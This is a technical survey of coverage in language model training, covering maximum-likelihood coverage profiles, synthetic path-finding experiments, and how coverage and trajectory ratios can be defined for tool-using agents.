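The simplest example of the gap between KL divergence and the coverage profile has two possible responses. Suppose the rare one has probability 0.001 under the corpus distribution, and the training set contains 500 responses. The rare response then has a 61% chance of never appearing in the training set. If it never appears, maximum likelihood sets its probability to zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The coverage profile is just 0.001 at every N from 2 upward, because the model misses only the rare response.

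With 10,000 training responses, the rare one appears about ten times, and the model underestimates its probability by a factor of more than two only about 3% of the time. So either the response is rare enough that missing it adds little to the profile, or it is common enough for the model to learn it. In both cases the profile is at most on the order of 1/*n*.

Chen and colleagues use "missing mass" for the probability of whatever the model had no chance to learn from its training data. A real language model never assigns exactly zero probability, but it can assign extremely small ones, and the KL divergence includes the full logarithm of each such error. The coverage profile records only that the error exceeded a factor of N, so it penalizes these errors less. That is reasonable for someone who cares about the average prompt, but less reassuring for someone who cares about a rare response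 that the model will practically never write.

### The theorem

The main theorem extends this to general classes of models. It assumes that the corpus distribution is one of the distributions that the architecture can express. Then, for any N of at least 8, the maximum likelihood model satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

$$\text{Cov}_N \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\alpha>0}\left\{\frac{\log R(\alpha)}{n}+\alpha\right\} \;+\; \frac{\log R(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

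*R*(α) measures how rich the class of models is. It is the smallest number of representative models needed for every model in the class to be within α of one of them on the log probability of every response. (Mathematicians call this a covering number, which is unrelated to coverage as used here.) The constant *c* is small.

The first term, which Chen and colleagues call fine-grained, counts representatives at a high resolution, as ordinary bounds on learning a distribution do, but divides the result by log N. The second, coarse-grained term accounts for missing mass. It counts models as different only if their probabilities for some response differ by a factor of about N^*c*, so the count shrinks as N grows. Neither term contains the length of the response or the largest possible ratio between two models. Length can still affect them through *R*, however, because small disagreements about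 tokens add up over a long response.

#### Why maximum likelihood rejects models with poor coverage

The proof compares each candidate with the true distribution on the training data. If a candidate gives the responses that make up 1% of the corpus distribution at most a thousandth of their true probability, a training set of 100,000 responses will contain about 1,000 of them. On each one, the candidate's log probability is at least 6.9 nats lower than the true distribution's, which adds up to a deficit of about 6,900 nats before the other responses are counted.

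The candidate can recover part of this deficit by moving the probability it withheld to the other responses, which gains it about 0.01 nats on each of them, or 1,000 in total. It can also gain by chance, if the sample happens to contain responses to which it assigns relatively high probability. But because every model's probabilities add up to one, the chance that a given candidate gains a further *t* nats this way is at most e^(−*t*). Even the luckiest of e^1,000 candidates is unlikely to gain much more than 1,000 nats. The two gains total about 2,000 nats, against a deficit of 6,900. The candidate therefore has a lower likelihood than the true distribution, and since the true distribution is also available, maximum likelihood doesn't choose the candidate.

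This argument doesn't depend on how badly the candidate fails on the responses it undercovers. If the factor were a billion instead of a thousand, the deficit would only be larger. By contrast, a bound on KL divergence has to control those extreme ratios, which grow with the length of the text. The factor 1/log N appears because each undercovered response adds at least log N to the deficit.

The argument can fail only at the claim that about 1,000 undercovered responses appear in the sample. If none of a candidate's undercovered responses appear in the training data, the candidate is not penalized for them. The coarse-grained term limits how much probability these missed responses can have, and the limit holds for all candidates at once.

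#### How strong the result is

Older bounds based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, also avoid the dependence on length, but they give the same limit for N = 2 as for N = 1,000,000. The new theorem's bound improves with N, but slowly. Going from 10 draws to 10,000 divides the fine-grained term by four, and for simple classes the coarse-grained term dominates anyway. For each of the two terms, Chen and colleagues also construct classes for which maximum likelihood does no better than that term, so a sharper analysis can't remove either in general. If the class is convex, which roughly means that mixing two of its models gives another model in the class, the fine-grained term shrinks like a power of N. Classes of neural networks are not convex in this sense.

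The theorem also doesn't give a number for any actual language model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that covering numbers are a conservative measure of the richness of modern networks, which generalize better than these counts suggest. The theorem does show how coverage depends on N, on the amount of data and on length.

### How length comes back in

Chen and colleagues use autoregressive linear models to work out the dependence on length. For each possible next token, such a model computes features from that token and the text so far, then combines them into a score using adjustable weights. It then turns the scores into probabilities. The last layer of a transformer does the same, but a transformer also learns its features, while a linear model's features are fixed.

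With few features, the bound on the profile contains the length only inside a logarithm. With arbitrarily many, they prove that on average over training sets

$$\text{Cov}_N \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n\log N}} + \frac{B^2}{n}$$

where *B* limits the size of the features. The quantity σ², the inherent variance, adds up over all tokens how much the features vary given the text before them. A token that follows almost automatically from what precedes it adds almost nothing. A proof of 1,000 tokens that involves 20 real choices might thus have an inherent variance near 20, for features of size one. At N = 1,000, bringing the first term down to 5% would then take on the order of 1,200 training responses, compared with 58,000 if every token were a real choice. In the worst case σ² is proportional to length, and the number of training responses must then grow with length too.

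These results concern the model with the highest likelihood. Actual training follows gradients through the corpus, often in a single pass, and this can make coverage depend on response length again. For plain stochastic gradient descent with one update per response, Chen and colleagues prove that the undercovered share can remain at least on the order of *H*/(*T* log N) after *T* updates, where *H* is the response length, even when the inherent variance is at most 1. On some prompts, the gradient grows with response length, so the step size has to be on the order of 1/*H* or training diverges. But on other prompts the gradient is small, and with such a small step size the model needs on the order of *H* updates to learn anything.

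Gradient normalization solves this by dividing each update by the length of the gradient vector plus a small constant, which limits how far any single batch can move the model. This removes the dependence on *H* from the bound. Normalizing introduces a bias, but averaging over a batch of responses keeps it small. Reaching a very low profile also takes more data than it does with exact maximum likelihood. The Adam optimizer, which is common in language model training, also rescales its updates, but separately for each coordinate. Chen and colleagues suspect that it has a similar benefit but haven't proved it.

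They have two other remedies. One lets the model keep taking small gradient steps on its own output while it generates a response, which also makes the bound independent of response length. The other applies to distillation when the teacher's token probabilities are known, and lets training ignore the rest of a response once the teacher and student have diverged too much on it.

### The path-finding experiments

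The small transformers in the path-finding experiments have a design similar to GPT-2's. The nodes of each graph are arranged in layers, and a path leads from a source through one node per layer to a target. Some nodes are dead ends. The prompt lists the connections, and the response lists the nodes of the path. The training data come from a policy that uses a rule to pick a path, often from several valid ones. With this setup, the experimenters can compute the exact ratios, which nobody can do for a real corpus.

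#### Varying the length

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. Of these graphs, 94% had only one valid path. In another 5%, half of the layers offered two usable nodes, and the training policy chose between them by a rule that involved every usable node in the graph and was too hard to learn from the 512,000 training examples. In the last 1%, the policy picked one of 16 valid paths at random. At the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to the number of layers, while the coverage profile at N = 16 showed no dependence on the number of layers.

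Suppose a model learns everything except the difficult rule, and guesses wherever that rule applies. On those graphs it chooses among 16, 256 or 4,096 valid paths, depending on the number of layers, so the probability it gives the correct path is too low by exactly that factor. The contribution to the KL divergence rises in proportion to length, from 0.14 to 0.28 to 0.42 nats, while the coverage profile at N = 16 is 5% in all three cases. At N = 1,000, however, the profile would depend on length. It would be zero for the two shorter lengths and still 5% for the longest. The experiment is a good illustration that KL divergence can grow with length while coverage stays the same, but this result depends on the choice of N and follows largely from fixing the share of unlearnable graphs at 5%.

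#### Training for longer

The other experiment produced the earlier finding that the profile predicts success better than the KL divergence when N is larger. After pretraining on a mixture of graphs, the models trained further on graphs with four valid paths each. The training policy followed one rule in 90% of these graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. Telling the two kinds apart required a computation over a hidden half of the nodes, which the models didn't learn. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but the profile improved and then got worse.

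An idealized model that has learned both rules but has no information about which one applies can either split its probability equally between the two paths or match the frequencies in the data.

| Probability given to the two paths | KL divergence | Profile at N = 4 | One attempt | 4 attempts | 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 94% | 99.98% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 10% | 82% | 93% | 97% |

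The last three columns give pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Matching the frequencies halves the KL divergence and is clearly better for a single attempt. The advantage is gone by four attempts, and with twelve the equal split almost never fails, while the frequency-matching model still fails 3% of the time. Continued training moved the real models roughly from the first row toward the second, so Chen and colleagues find that coverage is best partway through training, when the model does equally well on both kinds of graph.

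This result is compatible with the theorem that maximum likelihood produces good coverage, because the theorem applies only when the model can express the true distribution and the sample is large enough. These models couldn't learn to tell the two kinds of graph apart, so giving up on the rarer kind increased the likelihood they assigned to the training data.

### Evidence from fine-tuning on mathematics

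Supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective as pretraining on a smaller set of prompts and model answers, which is closer to the theorem's setup. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, with a loss designed for 64 attempts per problem. The modified loss raised pass@64 by 7.8 percentage points and reduced single-attempt accuracy by 2.28%. This is the same trade as in the table, on a realistic task. Maximum likelihood therefore achieved considerably less coverage than was possible, at least in that experiment, where the models trained on final answers without the reasoning.

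*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared ways of choosing among the versions of a model saved during training. Choosing by the quality of generated answers worked better than choosing by the prediction loss on the same number of held-out examples, but it remained unclear whether it worked better than keeping the last version. So the prediction loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, as the path-finding experiments would suggest, but the late deterioration in those experiments isn't necessarily large enough to matter in practice.

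Both studies concern fine-tuning. Pretraining experiments on a large model would be harder to interpret, because the corpus distribution is unknown and researchers could observe only task success. The theorem's central claim is that next-token prediction covers the corpus distribution better than the KL divergence would suggest, and the direct evidence for this still comes from the work with synthetic graphs.

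### If the model can't express the true distribution

The result assumes that the architecture can express the data distribution exactly, but no architecture of limited size can do this for all human text. Chen and colleagues prove that when the assumption fails, maximum likelihood can choose a model with poor coverage even though one with perfect coverage is available, and that more data doesn't help.

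A simple version of their construction has two types of prompt, each with two equally likely answers. The first model gives the answers to the common prompts probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and is exactly right on the rare ones, so it never underestimates an answer's probability by more than a factor of 1.25. The second model is exactly right on the common prompts, but on the rare ones, which make up one prompt in 200, it gives one of the two answers a probability 1,000 times too low. The KL divergence is 0.020 for the first model and 0.016 for the second. With enough data, maximum likelihood therefore chooses the second, because a small error on nearly every prompt adds more to the KL divergence than a very large error on a few.

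This suggests that a language model with limited capacity will have worse coverage of rare skills. The theory gives a partial guarantee for convex classes, where the chosen model's profile is not much worse than that of the model with the lowest KL divergence in the class. Xu and colleagues show that maximum likelihood comes within a small constant factor of that lowest divergence, whatever the length, plus an error that vanishes with more data. But the lowest divergence is a sum over tokens. If the best available model is off by 0.01 nats per token, the divergence for a 1,000-token response is again 10 nats, which gives the useless bound of e^101 draws.

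### If the task's prompts differ from the corpus

The theorem also assumes that prompts come from the same distribution in pretraining and in later use. Chen and colleagues describe this assumption as easy to relax by adding another coefficient, which is correct, but the coefficient can be large. If some type of prompt is 20 times as common in use as in the corpus, the bound on the profile becomes 20 times as large. In the path-finding example, the idealized model's profile at N = 16 increases by this factor, from 5% on the training mixture to 100% for a user who asks only about the graphs with the difficult rule.

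This factor multiplies the one from the chain rule, which accounts for good responses being rare in the corpus even when the prompt is right. Both factors apply when someone uses a general model for a specialized purpose.

### What the corpus must already contain

Chen and colleagues' remaining assumption is that the corpus contains good responses to the task. They don't prove this, and could hardly have done so, because it depends on what people have written, and their theorems cover only how a learning method treats whatever text it receives. A model can reproduce its corpus perfectly and still have no coverage of a task that the corpus doesn't contain. More than a year later, in their work on policy optimization, Huang and colleagues still describe good coverage by the base model as a "central premise" of post-training, the stage that follows pretraining.

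The premise is quite believable for school mathematics, since many people have written out complete solutions, but less so for tool use. Suppose that prompts resembling an agent's task make up one in 100,000 of the prompts in the corpus, and that one in ten of the texts that follow them is a successful run. Successful runs on such tasks are then one in a million of the corpus's responses. To guarantee a profile of at most 10% on the task, the model's profile relative to the whole corpus has to be below one in ten million. Ten million training responses would contain only about ten successful runs. The theorem's bound requires far more than ten million responses, because the coarse-grained term also contains the logarithm of the number of representative models. If that logarithm were 1,000, the bound would require around ten billion.

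These numbers are only illustrative, and the failure of a guarantee doesn't imply that the model fails. The form of the text also matters, because the theory requires complete good responses. A tutorial that lists the correct commands leaves out parts of a complete agent run, such as the output of each command, the mistakes and the recovery from them.

Developers can supply what the corpus lacks by fine-tuning on demonstrations, and the theorem applies to that stage too, with the demonstrations as the data distribution. In a controlled test, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* fine-tuned models on text in which a film quotation made up 20% of the examples. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the exact quotation then succeeded quickly, but it failed with models that almost never produced the quotation. Fine-tuning on narrow demonstrations may, however,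 reduce a model's coverage of other correct solutions. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), fine-tuning concentrates probability on the limited set of solutions it is given, and pass@k can fall while accuracy on a single attempt rises.

A model might also do more than the premise requires by combining steps it learned from separate texts. If it takes each of 30 steps correctly with a probability of 95%, it completes the whole run 21% of the time, even if no document contains such a run. At 80% per step, it completes about one run in 800. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it measures everything against the probability that the corpus distribution gives to the complete response, and that probability is hard to specify for a run nobody has written down. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes measuring two things separately before any further training: how often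 the base model produces a full solution, and how reliably it carries out each component step when the prompt specifies which one to perform. High scores on the steps would not be enough to predict full solutions, because the model doesn't have to decide what to do next when it is tested on single steps.

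## How can coverage be defined for an agent that acts through tools?

An agent writes only part of its run. The rest is search results, error messages, file contents and user replies, whose probabilities nobody can compute. Defining coverage for an agent first requires deciding what counts as a state, and the size of the coverage coefficients depends heavily on that decision.

### The agent loop as a decision process

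Given a task, the model writes an action, usually some reasoning followed by a tool call. The harness, the software around the model, executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next action. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, model this loop as a Markov decision process whose state is the history, which consists of the prompt and all earlier tool calls and their outputs. The process lasts a fixed number of turns (20 in their training runs and 50 in evaluation), and if the agent finishes early, empty actions fill the remaining ones. The reward is 1 or 0 and comes at the end, for example from tests of the software that the agent was supposed to repair.

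With histories as states, the Markov property holds automatically, because the history contains everything the agent has seen and done. The computer also holds information the agent hasn't seen, such as the contents of files it has never opened. Given a history, these contents have a probability distribution, and averaging over it gives a probability for every possible tool result. This fails only if something outside the history influences the actions, such as an engineer who looks at the files and steers the agent without the log recording it.

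The price is that states almost never recur, because a history, like a text, can arise in only one way.

### What cancels in a trajectory ratio

In a single-turn task, a language model can produce a complete trajectory without outside help. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, point out that this no longer works over several turns, because an environment has to respond after each one. The probability of a run therefore has two kinds of factors:

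$$P(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here *x* is the task, *h* the history, *a* the action and *o* the tool result at each turn. The model's probabilities π are known, but the environment's probabilities *E* generally are not. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) uses only the first product as the policy's probability of a trajectory. This equals the run's probability if the tools always return the same result for the same call. Otherwise the two differ, and Jia and colleagues use separate symbols for them.

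The trajectory ratio is the probability of a run under the target policy divided by its probability under the behavior policy. If both policies face the same environment, the unknown factors cancel:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{behavior}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Suppose an agent runs a flaky test, sees an error message that appears 30% of the time, and then applies the right fix. The behavior policy runs the test with probability 0.5 and, after seeing the message, applies the fix with probability 0.2. For the target policy, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. The whole run has probability 0.03 under the behavior policy and 0.216 under the target policy, a ratio of 7.2. Multiplying the action ratios, 1.8 and 4, gives the same number, so we can compute it without knowing how often the message appears.

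Suppose the test software is updated before the target policy runs, and the message then appears only 3% of the time. The true ratio drops to 0.72, but the product of the action ratios is still 7.2. Correcting the product requires the probability of the message before and after the update, and a log of model outputs contains neither.

Such changes are common. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve on a command line. The typical defects they list for such benchmarks include bad instructions, inadequate tests, and environments that drift as outside software changes. They found defects of some kind in 28 tasks, and repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points.

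The environment can differ even when the software is identical. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task on which some models begin by installing a large set of data science packages. The installation succeeds with generous memory but runs out of memory under a tight limit, so the same action after the same history gives different results. When a new agent runs on larger machines than the old one did, the factors *E* no longer cancel.

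### Why concentrability loses its advantage

Jia and colleagues define trajectory concentrability as the largest trajectory ratio over all possible runs. The ordinary concentrability coefficient is never larger than this. Each policy's occupancy of a state-action pair is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that pass through it, and the ratio of two such sums cannot exceed the largest ratio between corresponding terms. The ordinary coefficient can be far smaller when different paths lead to the same state.

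When states are histories, paths never merge. Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*, show what this does to the ratio. The probability of reaching a history is the product of all action and environment probabilities along the one path that leads to it. Dividing one policy's probability by the other's cancels the environment factors and leaves

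$$\frac{d^{\text{target}}(h_t)}{d^{\text{behavior}}(h_t)} = \prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_{\text{behavior}}(a_i \mid h_i)}$$

The state ratio is therefore the trajectory ratio of the run so far. Including the final action gives the ratio of the complete run, so the two coefficients are equal. Zhang and Jiang study how to evaluate policies from logs. Some methods for this normally need only the state ratio to be small, while simple reweighting needs the whole trajectory ratio to be small. When histories serve as states, both need the trajectory ratio to be small.

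Coverage can look much worse when it is measured over histories instead of underlying states. For example, an agent may have to read five files before it can do anything useful. The behavior policy reads them in random order, and the target policy always reads them alphabetically. There are 120 possible orders, so the alphabetical history is 120 times as likely under the target policy. With ten files, the ratio would be over 3.6 million. But the computer is in the same condition after any order, and the agent has seen the same text. A state that recorded only which files the agent has read would have a ratio of 1 at that point. Zhang and Jiang look for coverage conditions based on such underlying states, but whether those conditions fit a language model agent depends on what the state leaves out of the history.

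### Growth with the number of turns

Suppose the target policy makes every action in a 50-turn run 1.2 times as likely as the behavior policy does, for instance 60% instead of 50%. The trajectory ratio is then 1.2^50, or about 9,100. If every action is twice as likely, the ratio is about 10^15, so the behavior policy produces that run at most about once in 10^15 attempts on average.

The largest ratio might belong to a very rare run, so it is worth looking at an average too. The second moment of the trajectory ratio is the mean of its square over the behavior policy's runs. It equals the mean of the ratio itself over the target policy's runs, which makes it the average coefficient from the analysis of Best-of-N, applied to whole runs. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, give its growth for independent steps with identically distributed ratios:

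$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{behavior}}\big[w(\tau)^2\big] = (1+\chi^2)^T$$

Here χ² is the variance of the one-step ratio, without the factor of one half used in the penalty for pessimistic sampling. The formula holds for independent steps because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, and each squared ratio has a mean of 1 + χ². An agent's turns are not independent, but the formula still holds if χ² is the same at every history. If χ² varies between two limits, the second moment lies between the corresponding powers of 1 + χ².

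| Turns | Largest ratio, 1.2 per turn | Largest ratio, 2 per turn | Second moment, χ² = 0.01 | Second moment, χ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1,024 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 10^15 | 1.6 | 117 |
| 200 | 7 × 10^15 | 10^60 | 7.3 | 190 million |

A χ² of 0.1 is a modest difference, such as when the behavior policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the target policy chooses one of them 66% of the time. Over 50 turns, the second moment is 117 and the largest ratio is more than 900,000. The earlier limits on selection with a flawed reward model depend on the square root of the average coefficient, so treating a whole run as a single response can make the reward model's error count about 11 times as much.

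The table also shows that when the policies are very similar, with a χ² of 0.01, even 200 turns are manageable. Only turns on which the policies differ affect the product. If they agree on 45 of 50 turns and differ by a factor of 2 on the other five, the ratio for the run is 32.

The ratio also counts differences that have no effect. Suppose the behavior policy words the comment before each command in one of four equally likely ways, and the target policy always uses one of them. This contributes a factor of 4 per turn, or about 10^30 over 50 turns, although the commands are identical. Treating all wordings of a command as one action would remove this factor, but it would require deciding which texts are equivalent and adding up their probabilities. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that ratios for complete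 runs can be very large, based on a comparison of a trained agent with its base model. However, the measurement doesn't separate differences in wording from differences in what the agent did.

### Finite ratios and true zeros

A language model computes next-token probabilities with a softmax function, which never gives exactly zero, so in principle the model can write any text and no action ratio is infinite. But a command can still be so improbable that, for practical purposes, it has no coverage. If a command has 40 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of one in ten, the whole command has a probability of 10^−40.

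The same problem affects definitions based on what an agent could ever do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines the capability boundary as the set of problems an agent solves at least once given unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this would include every question with a short answer, since a softmax gives that answer a nonzero probability and the model could write it by luck. The experiments use 64 attempts, so the measured boundary depends on that number.

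#### Zeros from the sampler

Some token probabilities become exactly zero when the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, a common method, keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total probability such as 0.95. *Stale but Stable* (2026) notes that the behavior policy then gives zero probability to all other tokens, while the policy in training may still choose them.

Suppose the cut-off removes 1% of the probability at each token on average. If the same model writes 100 tokens without the cut-off, there is a 63% chance that at least one token is impossible under truncated sampling. Over 50 turns of 100 tokens, this is practically certain. The log could therefore contain almost none of the target's runs, even though the two policies share all their weights. *Stale but Stable* mentions two remedies: applying the same cut-off to the target policy, or collecting data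 without any cut-off. Its experiments use the second.

Sampling can also be so concentrated that it has nearly the same effect as a cut-off. Jiang and colleagues warn that a nearly deterministic agent produces data about only a few actions at each history. They suggest collecting conversations with a more varied agent, for example by having the model pick a random tone, response length or use of emoji. This should help with sales conversations, but an agent that always edits a file in the same way would need variation in its choice of tools, which a different tone wouldn't provide.

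#### Zeros from the environment

Other zeros come from the environment and can't be detected from the model's probabilities. Suppose the old agent lacked permission to write to a database, so any attempt was refused. A new agent with permission tries the same command after the same history and succeeds. The action ratio is finite, but the successful result had zero probability in the old environment, so the true trajectory ratio is infinite. A redesigned website has the same effect if it returns pages that the old one never did. If instead a logged result can no longer occur, the ratio is zero, and the logged run is of no use for the new environment.

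Adding a tool normally changes the history before the agent's first action, because the harness describes the available tools in the prompt. Strictly speaking, no logged run then has the same starting state as a new run. Ignoring the difference in the prompt assumes that it doesn't affect anything that follows, which is doubtful for a tool meant to change what the agent does.

A single gap of this kind removes coverage only for the runs that meet it. If the target policy uses a forbidden action in 1% of its runs, the largest ratio is infinite, but the other 99% of runs still have finite ratios. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues' claim that one such gap makes the two distributions over runs mutually singular is therefore too strong, since it would mean that they have no runs in common. Gaps do accumulate over a run, however. If 1% of the target's runs meet a new gap at each turn, about 39% of them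 have met at least one after 50 turns. The log contains no evidence about those runs, and repeating the old agent's work would not add any.

### Success probability as coverage

Much of the trouble comes from comparing complete runs under two particular policies. Someone who only wants to find a successful run doesn't need that comparison. Huang and colleagues define response coverage for single complete responses, in a setting they describe as one-shot reasoning, but the same formula makes sense for runs:

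$$C_{\text{run}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{p(x)}\right]$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that one run on task *x* succeeds. If attempts are independent and each starts in a fresh copy of the environment, 1/*p* is the average number of attempts until the first success, just as it was for single responses. Files in a different order, other wordings and alternative solutions cause no problems, because every successful run counts toward *p*. Nobody has to know the environment's probabilities either, since running the agent draws from them.

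The quantity 1/*p* can still grow exponentially with the number of turns. If each turn has a 5% chance of an error that ruins the run, 1/*p* is 1.05 after one turn and 13 after 50. But only fatal errors increase it, whereas the trajectory ratio grows with every difference between the two policies. An agent that can repair its mistakes may avoid this exponential growth.

If the tools are deterministic, 1/*p* is also the smallest trajectory concentrability a perfect policy can have. The base model restricted to its successful runs reaches this minimum, as it does for single responses.

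This equality fails when tool results are random. Suppose a server reports error A or error B with equal probability, and each needs a different fix. The base model finds the right fix 10% of the time for A and 50% of the time for B, so it succeeds in 30% of runs and 1/*p* is about 3.3. Five in six of its successful runs involve B, but no policy can make B that common across all its runs, because the agent doesn't choose the error. A policy that always succeeds must fix A every time, which makes its runs with A 10 times as likely as under the base model. Its runs with B are twice as likely, so its average coefficient is 6.

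1/*p* is the right number for someone who can restart the whole task until it works, but it is too optimistic for someone who wants to train an agent that works whatever the server reports. Someone training such an agent should treat the two errors as separate tasks and average 1/*p* over them, which gives 6. In a long run with many random results, this average would require a separate success probability for each combination of results.

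Restarting isn't always possible, either. Zhu and colleagues mention financial and database operations as examples of actions an agent may be unable to undo. If the first attempt sends the wrong payment, the second starts from a different situation. The success probability is still well defined, but its inverse no longer measures how long a search would take.

### What the success probability belongs to

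For a plain language model with fixed sampling settings, the probability of a good response depends on the model, the prompt and the definition of "good". For an agent, it also depends on the environment, the harness and the number of turns.

Zhai and colleagues measure success for a given number of attempts and a given limit on searches. Some of their questions require two searches in sequence, such as finding the director of a film and then that person's nationality. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered 1.1% of these correctly without searching, 30.7% with one search and 36.3% with up to five. The model failed all 64 attempts on 23 of the 100 questions, so the average of 1/*p* is almost certainly much higher than 1/0.363, or about 2.8 attempts per success, and it may be infinite.

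Raising the turn limit can lower an agent's success rate. On questions that compare two independent facts, Zhai and colleagues found that the base model succeeded in 31.6% of attempts with up to two searches and in 18.6% with up to five. Their proof that a larger limit can't hurt relies on the agent being able to leave the additional turns unused, and it assumes that a run is the same under both limits until the shorter one takes effect. They measured each limit with separate runs, and the agent evidently behaved differently under the two limits, perhaps because a tight limit forced it to answer when it would otherwise have kept searching. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the prompt tells the agent how many turns remain, so the turn limit is part of the history and changing it changes the policy's input.

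The effect of a harness depends on the model. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks. Averaged over models, success rates differed little between harnesses, ranging from 42.9% to 45.2%. But GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 53.2% of attempts in the Claude Code harness and 64.7% in Hermes, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best in Claude Code, with 41.9% compared with 36.9% in Hermes. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compared harness differences with the variation between repeated runs, also concludes that a difference measured on one model doesn't carry over to another. Researchers therefore have to measure a model and a harness together.

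Some reported differences are much larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of about 50 software repair tasks, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with one harness and 34% with another. The harnesses came from different teams and differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.

Computing resources also affect what an agent can do. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on the same Terminal-Bench tasks and varied only the available resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under strict limits. Raising the limit to as much as three times the specified resources reduced crashes, but the gain in success was within the noise. Beyond that, success rose faster than crashes fell, because the agent could use approaches that needed more memory.

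The definition of success can have the largest effect of all. In one ShellBench task, the agent must choose a restaurant for a group and name the files behind the decision. It chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but met every criterion in only 152, mostly because it didn't name the required files in the others. Across all models and harnesses, it therefore took about one attempt on average to get the right restaurant and 3.5 to get a passing run. For GPT-6.1 Sol, missing file names were the only fault in eight of nine attempts in one harness and in one of nine in another.

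### The distribution over tasks

Even with all of this fixed, run coverage depends on the mix of tasks, because its formula averages over them. In the example with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, response coverage was 337 when the three prompts were equally frequent. If 90% of the tasks are easy, 9% medium and 1% hard, the same agent has a coverage of 12.7. Coverage is infinite if one task in a thousand is impossible.

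A coverage profile is again less sensitive. For runs, one can use the share of tasks on which the success probability is at most 1/N. At N = 100, this share is one third when tasks are equally frequent and 1% for the second mixture. Adding one impossible task in a thousand raises it by about 0.1 percentage points. But changing the mixture of tasks can still change the profile thirtyfold, even if the agent stays the same.

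A benchmark defines a distribution by listing its tasks, usually with equal weight. ShellBench comes closer than most to a realistic distribution. Koc and colleagues grouped more than 10 million requests to personal assistants into clusters and built tasks from the largest ones. This makes the average more relevant to common requests but leaves out unusual ones, which might account for most of the true coverage coefficient because 1/*p* can be very large for them.

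In an open-ended deployment, nobody fixes the list of tasks in advance. Users bring new tasks, stop asking for things that never work, and attempt harder ones when the agent improves, so the task distribution depends partly on the agent. One can still estimate coverage for last month's requests, or for a stated class of tasks in a stated environment. A claim that an agent has good coverage in general has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which tasks to average over.

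## Can a shorter description of the situation make coverage usable?

An agent's complete history almost never occurs twice, but many histories differ only in ways that don't affect what happens next. State abstraction treats such histories as a single state. Any run that passes through one of them then provides evidence about all of them, so coverage can improve greatly without new data. It is difficult to find a description that merges enough histories to improve coverage while keeping every detail that affects what happens next, and it is harder for agents that can't see their whole environment and whose actions depend on what they did earlier.

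### Ten edits in any order

Suppose a task requires one independent edit to each of ten files. As in the earlier file-reading example, the behavior policy uses a random order and the target policy always uses alphabetical order, so the trajectory ratio is 10!, or 3,628,800.

Now let the state be the set of edits already made. After *k* edits, the target policy has always completed the same set. The behavior policy has completed that set with a probability of one divided by the number of sets of size *k*, and it then picks the right next edit with probability 1/(10 − *k*). The ratio for the state and action together is

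$$\binom{10}{k}\,(10-k)$$

The ratio is 10 for the first edit, peaks at 1,260 for the fifth and sixth, and returns to 10 for the last. After all ten edits, both policies are in the same state and the ratio is 1. Merging also reduces nearly ten million possible histories to 1,024 states.

The coefficient still grows exponentially with the number of edits, but much more slowly. With twenty edits it is about 1.8 million, compared with a trajectory ratio of 2.4 × 10^18. Merging states further, so that each records only how many edits are done, would make the ratio 10 at every step, because the behavior policy makes any given edit at any given position one time in ten. But the number of edits doesn't determine whether a particular file still needs its edit, so the effect of the next action would depend on information the state leaves out.

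A valid state must have the Markov property, meaning that how the agent reached the state doesn't affect what happens next. The set of completed edits has this property only if the edits are independent. If one edit is a search-and-replace that also changes text inserted by another, the order matters and the set is not a valid state.

### Learning from final outcomes

Offline reinforcement learning usually assumes a reward for every step, but an agent's log may contain only a score for the whole run. Jia and colleagues study a simple remedy, which is to fit a per-step reward function so that its sum over each logged run matches the run's total, and then run an ordinary offline algorithm on the estimated rewards.

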